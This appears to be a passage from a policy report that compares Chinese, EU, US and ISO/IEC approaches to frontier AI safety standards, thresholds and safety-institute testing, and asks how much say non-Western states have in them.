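Zhang and colleagues, most of whom are at Chinese universities, see a "global convergence" on frontier safety policies. They are largely right about which dangers the policies cover. The EU code and the second version of the Shanghai framework both cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. California's law covers the same dangers except manipulation. TC260's framework, now in its third version according to *The Conscience Fallacy*, also covers weapons and loss of control. Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophe as an event with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and find this consistent with California's law and the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters.

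The structure is similar too, partly because the Chinese drafters borrowed it. An earlier paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), set out the yellow-line idea and presented it as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's. The Shanghai framework's stages, from risk identification to treatment, follow the general pattern of ISO's risk standards. There is much less evidence of borrowing in the other direction. The EU code and the Shanghai framework came out in the same month, so neither could have drawn much on the other's final text.

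Developers can agree on the list of dangers and still disagree on where to stop, because most of the texts either leave the threshold to the developer or describe it in words rather than numbers. A company in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco could both promise to withhold a model that gives "significant" help with a pathogen, yet disagree about whether the same test result crosses that threshold.

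Legal force differs even more. Chinese rules already require security assessments before a public launch, mostly on content, discrimination and individual rights. GB/T 45654, a voluntary standard from 2025, covers 31 such categories of risk with numerical pass marks. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators extend the approach to catastrophic risks and require developers to have frontier safety policies. That would bring China's rules closer to California's. The recommendation shows that China did not yet have such a requirement in late 2025.

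Chinese companies have made softer promises. Seventeen, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed commitments in December 2024 to assess models before release and test them throughout their lifecycle. Five more joined an updated version in July 2025 that also mentions misuse in "frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack ability but did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot compare them with results for Western models.

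### How much non-Western states shaped these texts

Countries did not vote on any of the documents in the first table, so a country could influence them only by joining the drafting or having its own text adopted. None of the chairs of the EU code came from a non-Western institution. G42's framework is non-Western, but it follows a model others had already set, and its home government did not write the code or the state laws.

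China is the exception because it has its own texts. These have little standing abroad so far, although Western researchers read them. A 2026 paper on open problems in risk management, by Ziosi and colleagues including Brian Tse of Concordia AI, cites the Shanghai framework among the independent proposals. A non-Western organisation can gain influence more easily through research than through regulation, because research does not require anyone to grant it a seat.

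China is also building a forum in which it has more say. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose aims include safe and fair development, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). That report lists contributors from Smart Africa, the Arab ICT Organization, Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and a Brazilian university, alongside British and French experts, but its writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the conference itself, which is based in China. Smaller states seem to be in much the same position here as in SC 42, listed as participants while others do the drafting.

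### What SC 42 has under way

SC 42 has several projects on generative AI. The newest projects in its 2025 plan include China-led guidance on the risks of generative AI, a series on testing, and guidance on reporting AI incidents. The incident guidance would fill a gap that the Oxford team identified. Some of the groups also plan to work on AI agents. The data group listed context management for agents as work for the following year, and the applications group expected to look for agent projects within three years.

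No entry in the groups' roadmaps mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. The closest is a "potential AGI related topic" that the Chinese-convened group on computing placed five or more years from September 2025, or late 2030 at the earliest, as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 records. By comparison, Anthropic published its first framework and two major revisions in less than three years.

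After that roadmap, SC 42 took up Singapore's project on testing generative AI. The project deals with hostile prompts and could serve as a method for frontier tests, but it does not set a level at which a model fails. The 2026 proposals that address thresholds or severe risks, such as the second Shanghai framework and its open-weight companion, came from outside the committee. In the United States, CAISI, NIST's renamed safety institute, started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026.

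### The network of safety institutes

Governments could also use the specialists at AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. The first institutes appeared in Britain and the United States in late 2023. Ten members founded an international network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Only Kenya and Singapore were non-Western. China and India, the two non-Western states with the most influence in SC 42, were not founding members.

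The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and describes the work better, since members mostly develop test methods. They tested AI agents together in 2025 and published their points of agreement on automated evaluations in February 2026. This work could go straight into a standard, but it covers how to measure a model, not which results are too dangerous.

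Kenya's membership gives it access to methods that few African governments could develop alone, but it does not provide models to test. Developers decide which institutes see an unreleased model, and they have more reason to give access to a government that can regulate them.

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) proposed that institutes help write frontier standards and compared three possible groups.

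| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

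The Seoul group consists of ten Western or long-established members and Singapore. Fort's scheme would give the standards that matter most for severe risk to this group, in which non-Western states have the least say. Fort accepts that China in particular might reject these standards, but expects other countries to copy them because of the institutes' reputation. They might, much as governments copy ITU texts, but copying a threshold would give them no say in setting it.

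The scores are Fort's own judgements. Fort gave SC 42 a low score for expertise because its members are general standards bodies. Those bodies appoint specialists from companies and universities, so the score fits the members better than the working groups. It is probably still right for frontier risk, because the people who have tested whether a model can help with biological weapons mostly work for a few developers and institutes.

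A bilateral arrangement between the United States and China looks harder now than it did in 2024, when Fort hoped that a summit in Paris would provide political backing for one. China has since set up bodies that could take part, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. An agreement between the two countries would cover most frontier models but leave out India, Brazil and all of Africa.

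Scholefield and colleagues would give the institutes much more power. Under their proposed treaty, a network of institutes would audit models trained with more than a set amount of computing power and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. Membership would matter far more than it does today, because a state outside the network would have no say over whether a model that affects it goes ahead.

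### The case for moving the work into ISO/IEC, and against it

ISO and IEC would give every participating country a vote on the text, which no developer or institute offers. Requiring a ballot for each change would also make it harder to weaken a threshold quietly. A finished standard could spread through the usual channels, such as adoption by national bodies and citation in regulations. A company framework has none of these advantages unless a legislature intervenes, as California's did.

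Standards experts could also fix much of what is wrong with the frameworks. In the 2026 paper, Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems into three kinds: those where the science is unsettled, those where frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where companies fail to do what everyone agrees on. A committee can help with the second kind by settling definitions, and with the third by writing clear requirements that an auditor can check.

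SC 42 cannot settle by vote how to test whether an AI system is safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's institute has warned that its own tests can't certify a system as safe. If SC 42 fixed a test in 2027 and published it after the usual 18 to 36 months, the standard would describe an earlier generation of models and methods, and companies could cite it as proof of safety for several more years. Members can revise a standard early, but the normal review comes after five years.

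Secrecy is a further obstacle. ISO members circulate drafts to dozens of countries and sell the final text. A useful test of whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons includes questions and answers that nobody should circulate, so the committee could standardise how to run the test but not its contents.

Companies also have a strong position in SC 42, and consensus favours wording that all of them can accept. If a threshold were strict enough to stop a release, the developers closest to it would resist it. The result would probably be a clause like those in ISO/IEC 42001, which tells each developer to set its own limit. But developers already set their own limits in their frameworks, so the alternative to an SC 42 standard is rules that companies wrote by themselves.

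It probably makes sense to divide the work. Definitions of risk, the reasons a developer has to give for a threshold, the form of incident reports and the qualifications of outside testers change slowly enough for SC 42 to handle. Capability tests and the thresholds themselves need revision every few months, so the institutes and the EU's AI Office are better suited to writing them. Fort suggests that the institutes could hand finished texts to SC 42 to turn into international standards.

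That hand-over could leave non-Western states with little influence. If a national body submitted an institute text by the fast track, other countries could comment and vote yes or no, as they did on WAPI, but could not help draft it. If SC 42 used the same text to start a normal project, Indian and Chinese experts could change it, and Kenya or Brazil could at least comment before the structure was settled. The normal project would take at least a year longer.

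The alternative is to bring more countries into the testing first. The World Internet Conference's report assessed 24 countries from public information and found that about two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for setting standards, while fewer than 40% had them for red teaming and other adversarial testing. A vote in ISO is of limited use to a country that cannot check whether a proposed test works. A government would probably gain more influence over frontier rules by funding a small team that can run safety tests in its own languages than by sending another delegate to a plenary, if it can afford only one.
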